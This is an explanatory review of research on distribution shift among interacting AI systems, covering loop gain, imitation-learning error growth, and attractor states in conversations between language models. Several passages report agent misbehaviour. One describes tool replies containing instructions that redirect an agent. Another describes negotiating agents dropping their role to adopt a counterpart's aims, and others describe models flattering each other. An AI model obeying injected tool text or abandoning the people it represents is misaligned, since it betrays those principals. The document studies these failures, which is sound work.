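# How Interacting AI Systems Push Each Other Into Unfamiliar Behaviour

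## When other AI systems are the source of unfamiliar inputs

Developers train a machine-learning system on chosen examples, or through practice in a simulated environment, and then test it on similar material. After release, they no longer choose its inputs, some of which now come from other AI systems. A trading program reads prices that other trading programs have just moved. A customer-service agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) answers messages that a customer's own software wrote. If those other systems behave in ways that the training material did not contain, the receiving system may behave oddly too, and its odd behaviour then becomes input for the others. Some of these exchanges settle down within a few rounds, while others move every system further from its test conditions.

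### Distribution shift and test scores

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and the inputs it now receives. Statistically, the training inputs come from one probability distribution, P, and the current inputs from another, Q. Inputs or situations unlike those in training are called *out-of-distribution*. Test results are a less reliable guide to how a system will handle these than to how it will handle familiar ones.

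The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is one example. In less than a week at the end of February 2020, virus-related products filled the top ten Amazon search terms in several countries, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Unchanged software for inventory management, fraud detection and marketing, trained on ordinary shoppers' behaviour, began to misfire because people were acting differently. Robitzki's *Fried Circuits* mentions a firm that based its investment recommendations on the tone of news stories; the uniformly gloomy coverage disrupted its system.

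An ordinary test before release would not have caught this. Such a test trains the system on part of the data and scores it on the rest. Both parts come from P, so a high score is evidence about performance on P. Zech and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from a single hospital to train networks to detect pneumonia. The networks did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on unseen X-rays from the original one, as Plaut recounts in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*.

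*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures how much worse classifiers that flag malicious prompts perform on unfamiliar datasets. It reports AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A simple classifier that reads the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, scored 0.997 on the usual held-out data and 0.912 on prompts from a dataset not used in training. It therefore misranked about 3 in 1,000 pairs of malicious and harmless prompts on the first test and about 88 in 1,000 on the second.

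Agents that use software tools can lose far more. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on 6,050 tool-use tasks until it succeeded almost every time, then altered the tools. The version trained to imitate worked examples lost about 50 percentage points of accuracy when a tool kept its familiar name but had a new description forbidding its use. It lost 45 points when a tool's reply contained an instruction to switch to another tool, and it often carried on as though the reply had confirmed its plan. Before the extra training, the same model lost only 30 and 8.5 points in these two tests, though it started from a lower accuracy. A version trained by trial and error coped better with both changes, but its accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers reversed the order in which the tools depended on each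 other.

This happens partly because several rules often fit the training data equally well. Plaut describes an agent that learned to collect a coin in CoinRun, a simple video game, and succeeded about 95% of the time. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, because "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) derives the same effect mathematically in a simplified model of a neural network, where two trained versions with equal error on familiar inputs can have very different errors on certain shifted ones.

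A classifier's test score does carry some information about how it will handle moderate shifts in fixed collections of images and records. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that image classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar images usually had higher accuracy on unfamiliar ones too, along a nearly straight line, although it also reports "obvious counterexamples". In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real data, scores varied only slightly more out-of-distribution (an average standard deviation of 2.6%) than in-distribution (2.0%) after the researchers excluded two unusually noisy datasets. They suggest that their own precautions, such as training on several different domains, may account for this. Unlike these fixed collections, however, other agents may change in response to a system's outputs.

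### Why other agents are a special source of shift

When a system changes its behaviour, the agents around it react, which can make its inputs unfamiliar. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study a robot that predicts where its neighbours will move and keeps enough distance from them to cover its usual prediction error. Its engineers estimate that error from runs in which the robot kept no such margin. Once it does keep one, the neighbours move differently, and the earlier runs no longer describe them. Binny and Dixit call this an *endogenous* distribution shift because a change in the system's own controller causes it. They propose recalibrating after every round, and prove that the rounds converge if the loop gain, the factor by which one pass round the loop multiplies a small deviation, stays below 1.

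Agents also change when they learn from experience or when their developers replace the underlying model. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that both agents and designers have an incentive to keep adapting to everyone else, and that methods for training a single agent often ignore this or treat it as something external. Careful training can't solve the problem completely because, as Plaut argues, the world keeps changing, so an agent may eventually meet a situation that wasn't possible when its developers trained it. For example, it may interact with an agent that runs on a model released a year later.

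Another agent can also behave in a very large number of ways. If a counterpart in a negotiation has only five kinds of reply at each turn, ten turns allow 5^10 sequences, nearly ten million, before counting differences in wording, price or timing. Training can include at best a small fraction of these. Even in small games, a change of partner may be enough to take an agent outside what it was trained on. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) warns that such a change "can easily put the base agent's policy out-of-distribution", where a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions.

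An unfamiliar message can also have lasting effects. Lv and colleagues note that a tool-using agent chooses each action based on the request, all its own earlier actions and every reply so far. An odd reply at step 3 is therefore still part of the input at steps 4, 5 and 6 and can distort each of those choices. By contrast, when an image classifier misreads one photograph, the error does not affect how it classifies the next.

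### Distribution shift among the destabilising dynamics

Hammond and colleagues sort the risks from interacting agents into three kinds of failure (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors that can bring them about. One of the factors is "destabilising dynamics". Here they treat a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed equations. If the agents do not learn, the changing quantities are their actions and the state of their surroundings. If they do learn, their strategies change as well. Such a system can misbehave in five ways:

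- A *feedback loop* is an arrangement in which a system's output returns, through other systems, as part of its own input. It can amplify a deviation or damp it.
- In cyclic behaviour, strategies chase each other round without settling. Q-learning, a standard learning method, finds the best strategy for a lone agent under modest conditions, but it can circle indefinitely when several agents with partly opposed interests use it.
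- In chaos, tiny differences at the start lead to entirely different courses. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case among the most advanced AI systems of the time.
- A phase transition is an abrupt change in the behaviour of the whole group after a small change from outside, such as the arrival of new agents.
- Distributional shift is the fifth, with the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source. It can also set off a phase transition.

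Hammond and colleagues use a negotiating agent as an example of distributional shift. If its developers train it against counterparts whose tactics vary too little, it can become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high. They present this as a danger to expect and do not report an incident. Agents with a common goal have to settle on one of many workable conventions, for which a common language may be enough, but agents with different goals must judge what the other side will accept. An agent that has only faced counterparts who give way at the last moment will have learned to judge this poorly. High-stakes negotiations may also be rare in the training data, so the overconfidence would appear where the agent has the least experience to correct it.

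### Three tests for a full loop

The negotiation example involves a distribution shift but not necessarily a loop. The narrowly trained agent is out of its range, while its counterpart may be on familiar ground throughout. A full loop between two systems, A and B, has to pass three tests:

1. A takes B outside familiar inputs.
2. B's behaviour changes because of it.
3. That change takes A further outside its own familiar inputs.

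In an invented example, a manufacturer's customer-service agent was trained on chats with human buyers, who write a few sentences at a time. A retailer's purchasing agent was trained on exchanges with human sales staff, who take an hour to reply and seldom move more than 5% from the list price. When the two agents meet, the purchasing agent answers the opening offer within a second, with a numbered list of sixty conditions. The service agent never saw a human buyer do that in training. It did learn to offer a goodwill discount whenever a customer objects, so it responds to sixty objections at once by adding discount after discount, until the offer stands at 30% off. The unfamiliar message has changed its behaviour. The purchasing agent was already slightly outside its familiar range, because its training included no seller that replied instantly, and the unrequested 30% discount takes it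 further out. It responds with a hundred and fifty conditions, which are even less like the messages the service agent was trained on.

Small changes to this example would prevent the loop. If the service agent ignores everything after the tenth condition and sends its normal quote, its behaviour has not changed and no loop starts. If it offers a 30% discount, but the purchasing agent's training included clearance sales with discounts of that size, the purchasing agent accepts. The manufacturer has then made an expensive mistake on an out-of-distribution input, but there is still no loop.

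Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied similar pairs, in which language-model customers negotiated with language-model sellers over hotel rooms, cars and supplies. In 5 to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, one agent, more often the customer, dropped its own role and adopted its partner's language or aims. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a deal, so counting completed deals would have missed the problem. The experiments document the change in behaviour well, but not the rest of the loop. The researchers suggest that training may have emphasised speaking for businesses, which would make the customer's role unfamiliar, but they did not check whether the inputs were out-of-distribution. They also identified only one inconsistent agent per conversation, so they could not show whether one agent's drift had pushed the other further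 out.

### Patterns that resemble a loop

In one-way error propagation, mistakes pass from earlier steps in a chain to later ones, and later steps don't affect earlier ones. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each article and GPT-3.5 rewrite the article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This decline doesn't require unfamiliar inputs, because restyling a news article is ordinary work for a language model and each rewrite may simply lose a few facts.

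Such chains can still do serious damage. A *cascade* is a spread of failures in which each one helps cause the next. It may contain a return path but doesn't need one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described a scenario in which automation failures cascade across an economy.

Oscillation can be mistaken for AI systems pushing each other into unfamiliar behaviour, because each system's output does affect its later inputs. Suppose that two shops' pricing programs undercut each other from 10 dollars down to 7, jump back to 10 and begin again, and that both programs were trained on that whole range of prices. This is a feedback loop in which neither program receives an unfamiliar input. The loop may be harmless, but it can also defeat the purpose of a market. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Paes Leme and colleagues (2024) on automatic bidders in second-price auctions. This format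 should reward truthful bids, but the bidding can fail to settle on the bidders' true valuations of the goods.

Many systems can also fail at once because they share a model, data, a signal or a dependency, which is called a correlated failure. The inventory programs of early 2020 went wrong in the same weeks at different companies because shoppers' behaviour had changed, and would have done so without any contact between them. Removing the connection between systems would stop a loop but not a correlated failure. For example, the service agent's runaway discounts would stop if a human buyer replaced the hypothetical purchasing agent. Both can happen together, since a common shock may start a loop among systems that then respond to each other's errors.

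Interacting AI systems can cause harm without any of them misbehaving under distribution shift. Plaut sets aside these cases, in which each agent's behaviour is safe when considered individually but the combination does damage.

### What kind of evidence there is

Much of the research on these loops is theoretical. Binny and Dixit's proof holds if each side responds smoothly enough to changes in the other, and they test their method in simulations with two and three agents. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) models two agents that each learn from a mixture of their own output and the other's, and concludes that each agent's deviations contaminate the other. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025), Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues classify the risks that arise when language models exchange messages. They call their scheme conceptual and preliminary, with experiments to follow.

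Laboratory experiments show what particular systems do under controlled conditions, often in settings much simpler than real deployments. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that work on destabilising dynamics had mostly used small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms. Real incidents show what happens when the stakes are real, but their causes are hard to untangle. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms had contributed to the crash but had not caused it.

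Few studies of any kind directly measure whether a system was out-of-distribution. Most record that its behaviour changed or got worse, and infer the shift from that. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a shift from its possible consequences, which include altered courses of action and lower scores. The inference is risky because a system can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. A direct measurement would compare the new inputs with the training data, which the developers of most large language models do not publish. Other methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs can be unreliable. In the CoinRun experiments that Plaut describes, two established methods were no better than chance at deciding when the agent should ask for help. Researchers who report that one language model pushed another into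 unfamiliar territory have therefore usually inferred this from the second model's behaviour.

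## How deviations grow when two systems feed each other

A system can reach unfamiliar inputs even without a partner, because its actions partly determine its next inputs. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a human driver. The human keeps to the middle of the road, so almost every recorded image shows the view from there. When the program drives, it drifts a little to the left, where its camera shows a view that is rare in the recordings. It steers less accurately there and drifts further. Deviations can grow in the same way when two systems reply to each other, but the mathematics is easier to follow with a single learner.

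### One learner and its own mistakes

The steering program is an example of *imitation learning*, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that such a system's total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the learner picks a wrong action at a given step, measured in the situations that the expert met. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the learner would make about Tε of them. But a mistake can lead to a situation that the expert never showed, where ε no longer applies. The probability of making at least one mistake is at most Tε. In the worst case, the learner then gets every remaining step wrong, making at most T mistakes in total. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × Tε, or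 T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that means up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

Some tasks come close to this worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training the program always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction, so one wrong item makes the following ones wrong too, until another error cancels the first. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and about 17.7 over 200, nearly four times as many.

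More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. Adding more laps by a human expert did not improve its performance, because the laps were very similar and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner often got stuck against one because it had no example of how to get free.

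### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), adds those missing examples. The learner first trains on a recording of the expert performing the task. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The researchers add these labelled situations to the earlier data, retrain the learner on everything and repeat. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

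With enough rounds, DAgger produces a learner whose extra cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learners themselves reached during training, and u is the most a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant, and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again, because DAgger can't teach a learner to recover from an irreversible mistake.

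The benefit also depends on how much the learner affects its own inputs. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on handwritten words, where a program identifies each letter using the letter's image and its own guess at the previous letter. Accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 85.5%. A rival method that had been unstable in Super Mario Bros. also worked well here. Ross and colleagues attribute this to how little of the input depends on the program's own predictions (26 of 154 features).

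### When a co-player also determines the situations

Unlike a kart's race track, a *co-player* (another agent that a system interacts with, as partner or opponent) reacts to what the system does. DAgger covers the situations that the learner reached with the co-player it practised with. A different co-player, or the same one after an update, can lead the learner into situations that this training didn't cover.

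Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, use the example of an app that recommends routes to drivers and learns from recordings of an earlier version. If every driver obeys, the new app only has to match the old one in the traffic that occurs. But a driver who ignores the advice can create traffic that the recordings don't contain. Tang and colleagues construct a game in which a learner exactly matches the expert it copies in every situation that occurs when everyone obeys. One agent can still gain far more by disobeying the learner than by disobeying the expert, and the difference grows in proportion to the length of the game. More recordings of obedient agents would not help, because none would show what the expert does after a deviation.

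Very small games can have this problem. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) describes one with two players and three states. Player 2 decides whether the game moves from the first state to the second, where nothing is at stake, or to the third. In the third state they play a version of matching pennies, in which each player secretly picks heads or tails and the winner depends on whether the coins match. Player 2 would lose by going there against an expert, so recordings of expert play never include it. A learner trained to copy the expert therefore has no data on how to play the third state, and player 2 can now profit from going there. Freihaut and colleagues prove that no method of learning from fixed recordings can avoid this problem in every game, however many recordings it has.

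It helps if the learner can ask the expert what to do in any situation it meets, including those that expert play never reaches, as *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) also points out. Tang and colleagues propose a counterpart to DAgger that uses such questions. It limits how much more an agent can gain by disobeying the learner than by disobeying the expert, and the limit shrinks as the learner's error rate falls. In their constructed game, by contrast, this difference stayed large even though the learner copied the recordings perfectly. Freihaut and colleagues reduce the number of questions needed. Halving the permitted error multiplies their bound on questions by 4, compared with 256 for the best earlier method. Their bound still grows with the seventh power of the game's length, so a game twice as long could need 128 times as many questions. They acknowledge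 that an expert who can answer them is often unavailable. When two companies' agents reach a situation that no human negotiator has been in, it may be unclear whom to ask.

### Measured losses in chains of edits

These results are proofs about worst cases, mostly in small games. Measurements are available from chains in which language models repeatedly rewrite a text, although errors there mostly pass in one direction, from each rewrite to the next. In the BuzzFeed experiment by Hammond and colleagues, losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each of the eight rewrites could explain the whole decline. Later rewrites therefore need not have done more harm than earlier ones, as they would if errors made the text harder to handle. The experiment also used GPT-3.5, a model from the early years of chatbots.

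In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran longer chains with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models translated short English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. In the version produced after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined, and after fifty rounds the bus was receiving compensation. On news articles, Llama lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Lower randomness settings and stricter instructions reduced the loss.

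Mohamed and colleagues also had the two models share a chain, choosing one at random for each translation. This is closer to a loop, because a model can receive text that it altered earlier and the other model has altered since. The pair did slightly worse than either model alone when translating through French. Through Thai, it did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. Adding a second model didn't reliably speed up the loss. The study compared each version only with the original text, so it doesn't show whether the text ever became unfamiliar to the models.

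Much stronger models also damage documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each editing task was paired with an instruction to reverse it, so a model might split a ledger into separate files and then merge them again. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing reference answers. After 20 edits, each in a new session, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. Most models handled Python code almost without loss. Newer models also did much better than older ones, with the share of content kept rising from 14.7% for GPT-4o (November 2024) to 71.5%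 for GPT 5.4 (March 2026).

Short tests were poor predictors of results over long chains. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%), but after twenty, GPT 5 scored 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1%. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the damage to occasional round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, while other round trips were nearly perfect.

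The average loss shrank as the chain went on. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first two edits and 0.6 in the last two. When the researchers extended the chain to 100 edits, its score fell below 60%, but at a slowing rate. Errors therefore accumulated without the overall acceleration that a runaway loop would produce. This is limited evidence against acceleration, because a passage that is already wrong can't lose many more points, and fragile documents may fail early, leaving sturdier ones to fail later.

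### Loop gain

When two systems reply to each other, a deviation can return to the system that produced it. Suppose system A's message differs from its normal behaviour by d. System B's reply then differs from normal by b × d, and A's next message differs by a × b × d. Each round trip therefore multiplies the deviation by a × b, which is called the loop gain. The deviation grows if the loop gain is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Two repricing programs that each set their price at a fixed multiple of the other's would follow this rule exactly.

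The gain depends on both systems. If A multiplies every deviation by 1.5 and B halves it, the gain is 0.75, and after ten round trips less than 6% of the deviation is left. If another company's agent replaces B and multiplies deviations by 0.8, the gain is 1.2, and the same deviation grows to about six times its size in ten round trips. A is the same in both cases, so testing A alone could not distinguish them.

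A constant gain above 1 also makes a deviation grow faster than Ross and Bagnell's T². A deviation with no upper limit can keep multiplying, while a learner in their setting can lose only a fixed maximum at each step.

### A loop with a tipping point

The gain need not be the same for small and large deviations. In the following invented example, d measures how unusual a message is, and 1 marks the most unusual message in the training data. Both systems follow the same rule:

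- If d is at most 1, the reply deviates by 0.6d.
- If d is above 1, the reply deviates by 0.6 + 2(d − 1).

Within the familiar range, both systems have learned to pull the conversation back towards normal. The loop gain there is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so each round trip shrinks a deviation by almost two thirds. Outside that range they haven't been trained to do this, and each additional unit of deviation in a message adds two units of deviation to the reply.

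The tipping point is the value at which a reply deviates exactly as much as the message that prompted it. Solving d = 0.6 + 2(d − 1) gives d = 1.4. The table shows two conversations, one starting below 1.4 and one above it.

| Message | Start at 1.3 | Start at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A's opening message | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| B's first reply | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| A's first reply | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| B's second reply | 0.6 | 2.2 |
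| A's second reply | 0.36 | 3.0 |

From 1.3, the deviation shrinks slowly at first, then quickly once it is back in the familiar range. From 1.5, it keeps growing because its distance from the tipping point doubles with every reply outside the familiar range: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6. The next two replies bring the deviation to 4.6 and 7.8. The second conversation is a full loop because each system pushes the other further outside its familiar inputs, which changes the other's behaviour.

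Ordinary tests would not find this tipping point. If a developer takes test messages from the same source as the training data, the deviations will only go up to 1, and every conversation will settle down. Running more of these tests would not show what happens at 1.5. A developer who assumes that the gain stays at 0.36 will predict that a deviation of 1.5 shrinks to 0.54 after one trip, but it actually grows to 1.8. The result of testing one system alone at 1.5 wouldn't look alarming either, because the deviation in its reply is 1.6, only 7% larger.

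Stress tests that go beyond the training data could give some warning if the developer records how fast deviations shrink. At 1.3 the conversation still settles, so a pass-or-fail test would count it as a success. But 92% of the deviation remains after the first reply, compared with 60% in the familiar range.

An update can also move the tipping point. Suppose new versions of both systems reply with 0.8d in the familiar range and with 0.8 + 2(d − 1) beyond it. Deviations still fade in all the ordinary tests, but the tipping point is now 1.2. A deviation of 1.3, which used to fade, now grows to 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0. Learning agents can show a related effect. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Leonardos and Piliouras (2022) in which changing how much the agents explore (try actions other than the one that currently looks best) altered the number and stability of a game's equilibria.

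### What the example leaves out

Real replies also vary randomly, which the rule above ignores. A single disturbance has to exceed 1.4 to start a runaway, but small ones can add up. If every reply adds an extra 0.39 in the same direction, the deviation levels off just below 1, but at 0.41 it keeps growing and passes 1.4 at the thirteenth reply. Rare, large errors like those Laban and colleagues found could also take a conversation past the tipping point in one step, so a long record without trouble may only mean that such an error hasn't happened yet.

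Real deviations eventually saturate, meaning that they reach a limit and stop growing. A discount stops at 100%, and a message can't exceed the length that a model can read. If no reply in the example can deviate by more than 3, the conversation that starts at 1.5 reaches 3 and stays there. The pair then has two *attractors*, which are states that it settles into from many different starting points. One is normal behaviour at 0, and the other is abnormal behaviour at 3. Once the pair reaches 3, it won't return to normal unless something from outside brings the deviation below 1.4.

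A single number is also a crude description of a message, which can be unusual in length, tone, price and many other respects at once. Suppose each reply returns 50% of any deviation in length as a deviation in length and 60% as a deviation in tone, and returns 50% of any deviation in tone as tone and 60% as length. A developer who makes a message too long and checks only the length of the reply will see that deviation halve. But after a few replies, both deviations grow by about 10% with each reply. Delays and larger groups of systems complicate this further.

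Finally, the example assumes that both systems keep responding in the same way however strange the input is. A system that recognises a strange input may instead ask a human for help or fall back on a standard reply. If both systems in the example answered anything above 1.2 with a deviation of only 0.5, a starting deviation of 1.5 would fall to 0.5 and then 0.3 instead of growing. For this to work, the systems have to notice that the input is strange, which proved difficult in the CoinRun experiments. The cautious reply also has to be familiar to the other system. A purchasing agent that has never encountered a refusal or a long silence may respond to one with something even stranger.

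## Drift in long conversations between language models

A person talking to a chatbot can change the subject, object to an odd reply or leave. When two chatbots talk to each other, language models write everything after the opening message, and each reply becomes input for the next. These conversations often settle into recurring patterns, such as exchanging compliments until they contain little else. Something similar happens when one model repeatedly rewrites its own text, which is easier to study because only one model is involved.

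### One model rewriting its own text

When a language model repeatedly paraphrases its own output, the wording tends to alternate between two versions rather than drift further with every round. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase human-written English sentences for 15 rounds. One sentence described the filibuster in the US Senate. In round 7, GPT-4o mini called it a "safeguard" that stops a majority from "dominating" the minority. In round 8, the model used "protection" and "overpowering" instead, and in round 9 it returned to "safeguard" and "dominating".

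To measure the cycle, Wang and colleagues scored each version's similarity to the one from two rounds earlier, where 1 means identical text. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.83, and Llama-3-70B, whose cycle was weaker, averaged 0.60. A text and its direct paraphrase score only about 0.32.

The likely reason is that paraphrasing is reversible. If the second version is a good paraphrase of the first, the first is a good paraphrase of the second. Wang and colleagues found similar cycles in other reversible tasks, such as translating a text back and forth. When they showed the model the previous version as well as the current one and asked for something different from both, the cycle lengthened from two steps to three.

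Small disturbances mostly faded, as they do when the loop gain is below 1. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, although swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Passing the text among four different models did not break the cycle either, so adding a second model does not necessarily add variety. The procedure probably strengthened the effect, because in each round the researchers kept the most probable of ten generated candidates, which favours stock phrases. Keeping less probable candidates weakened the cycle but also preserved less of the meaning.

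Whether a text settles down can depend on the instruction. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) started a small model on a sentence about music connecting people and ran it for 50 rounds under each of two prompts. One prompt was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its meaning. Successive versions stayed close together, and their similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75, where 1 means the same meaning. The other prompt was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and the text never settled.

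Tacheny did not see the two-step cycles that Wang and colleagues found, but this may be because Tacheny measured meaning and they measured wording. Two alternating phrasings of one idea would look like a single stable state in a measure of meaning. Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines whether a loop settles, but the experiment used only one model and one starting sentence, so it shows only that the prompt can have this effect.

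### Claude in conversation with itself

The best-known attractor in conversations between models involves Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises what Anthropic reported in the model's system card, the document that describes its tests. When two copies of Claude talked to each other, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a tiny vocabulary. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

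Ko and Geiping saw something similar in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, in one of their own experiments, where they instructed two copies to argue for and against a public issue. The copies' messages shrank to phrases such as "Stillness shared" and finally "Here." Conversations can therefore end this way even when they aren't open-ended. Ko and Geiping picked this transcript as an illustration, though, so it doesn't show how often the newer model does this. They also cite Bricknell (2026), who found several distinct attractors in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and could predict from the opening conversation which one it would reach.

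### Debates between different models

Conversations between copies of the same model, which researchers call *self-play*, can't show what happens when two models have different habits. Ko and Geiping therefore compared self-play with *mixed-play*, in which the two models differ. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. One model received reasons to support a position and the other reasons to oppose it. Every debate on a topic began with the same neutral message.

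To compare the results, Ko and Geiping converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar content lie close together, and subtracted the average for the topic. In self-play, different models' debates began close together and then moved towards different endings. The *basin separation score* measures how distinct a model's endings are. It is the average squared distance between the model's final messages and those of the most similar other model, divided by the average squared distance of the model's own final messages from their centre. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as evidence of separation. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

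However, this score can't be below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the spread of the first set, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The score divides this average by the first spread, so it equals 1 plus a number that can't be negative. Two models with identical endings would score 2, and four of the eight models scored lower than that. The published figures imply that the centre of Gemini Flash's endings lies about 0.34 from the centre of Nemotron's, while Nemotron's own endings typically lie about 0.61 from that centre.

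Other results support a weaker version of the claim. When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with different random seeds, the models returned to similar regions, and the regions also appeared when neither side had a position to defend. When they grouped the endings by model, a standard clustering measure, which runs from −1 to 1, gave 0.07, which is weak but well above the result for randomly shuffled labels. The models therefore have recognisable ways of ending a debate, with a lot of overlap. If an attractor drew different debates together, the final messages should vary less from topic to topic than the first ones, but this happened for only three of the eight models (Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5).

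When two different models talked to each other (mixed-play), they usually ended up closer together than when each talked to a copy of itself (self-play). Across 17 pairs, the distance shrank by 23.6% on average. It fell by 68.0% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, two small OpenAI models, and grew by 1.3% between Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner, which they call *partnerward pull*. They measured model A's movement in a debate with model B along a line from A's self-play ending to B's. A pull of 0 means that A made no progress along this line, and 1 means that it went the whole way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.665. Ko and Geiping describe Haiku as resistant and GPT-4.1 nano as malleable.

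These two averages are not directly comparable, because GPT-4.1 nano debated only GPT-4o mini, while Haiku had five partners and never debated GPT-4.1 nano. However, both models debated GPT-4o mini. GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.364 further towards GPT-4o mini than GPT-4o mini moved towards it, while Haiku moved 0.507 less than GPT-4o mini did. The difference between GPT-4.1 nano and Haiku therefore remains when they are compared against the same partner, although one shared partner is limited evidence that a model is malleable in general.

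The next table shows Haiku's five pairings. The middle column gives the partner's pull minus Haiku's.

| Partner of Claude Haiku | How much further the partner moved | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.54 | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 32% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.48 | 37% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.26 | 2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.04 | 27% |

The difference for Qwen is too small to distinguish from zero. Nemotron moved much further than Haiku, but the two ended almost as far apart as in self-play, because models also move in directions unrelated to their partner's usual ending.

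Some of the pull may be ordinary variation, since two self-play debates on the same topic rarely end with the same message. If the recorded self-play debate happened to end unusually far from the partner's region, almost any other debate would end closer to that region, and the formula would count the difference as pull. Ko and Geiping report no self-play baseline for pull, so its absolute size is uncertain. But variation alone doesn't easily explain the ranking, because Haiku had lower pull than Gemini Flash even though Haiku's self-play endings were about four times as spread out.

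The text of the debates provides separate evidence that the models influenced their partners. Ko and Geiping had another language model rate each message for traits such as agreement and flattery. When Haiku debated itself, about a third of its argumentative content was commentary on the conversation, compared with about 12% for Qwen 3.5, the next highest. Other models' share of such commentary was on average about 15 percentage points higher when they debated Haiku than when they debated themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two sides had really tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as an insight and began to analyse the conversation too.

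Flattery spread in the same way. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite started by debating school uniforms, but after expressing some appreciation for each other, they were mostly exchanging thanks and calling each other inspiring.

### Customers that start talking like sellers

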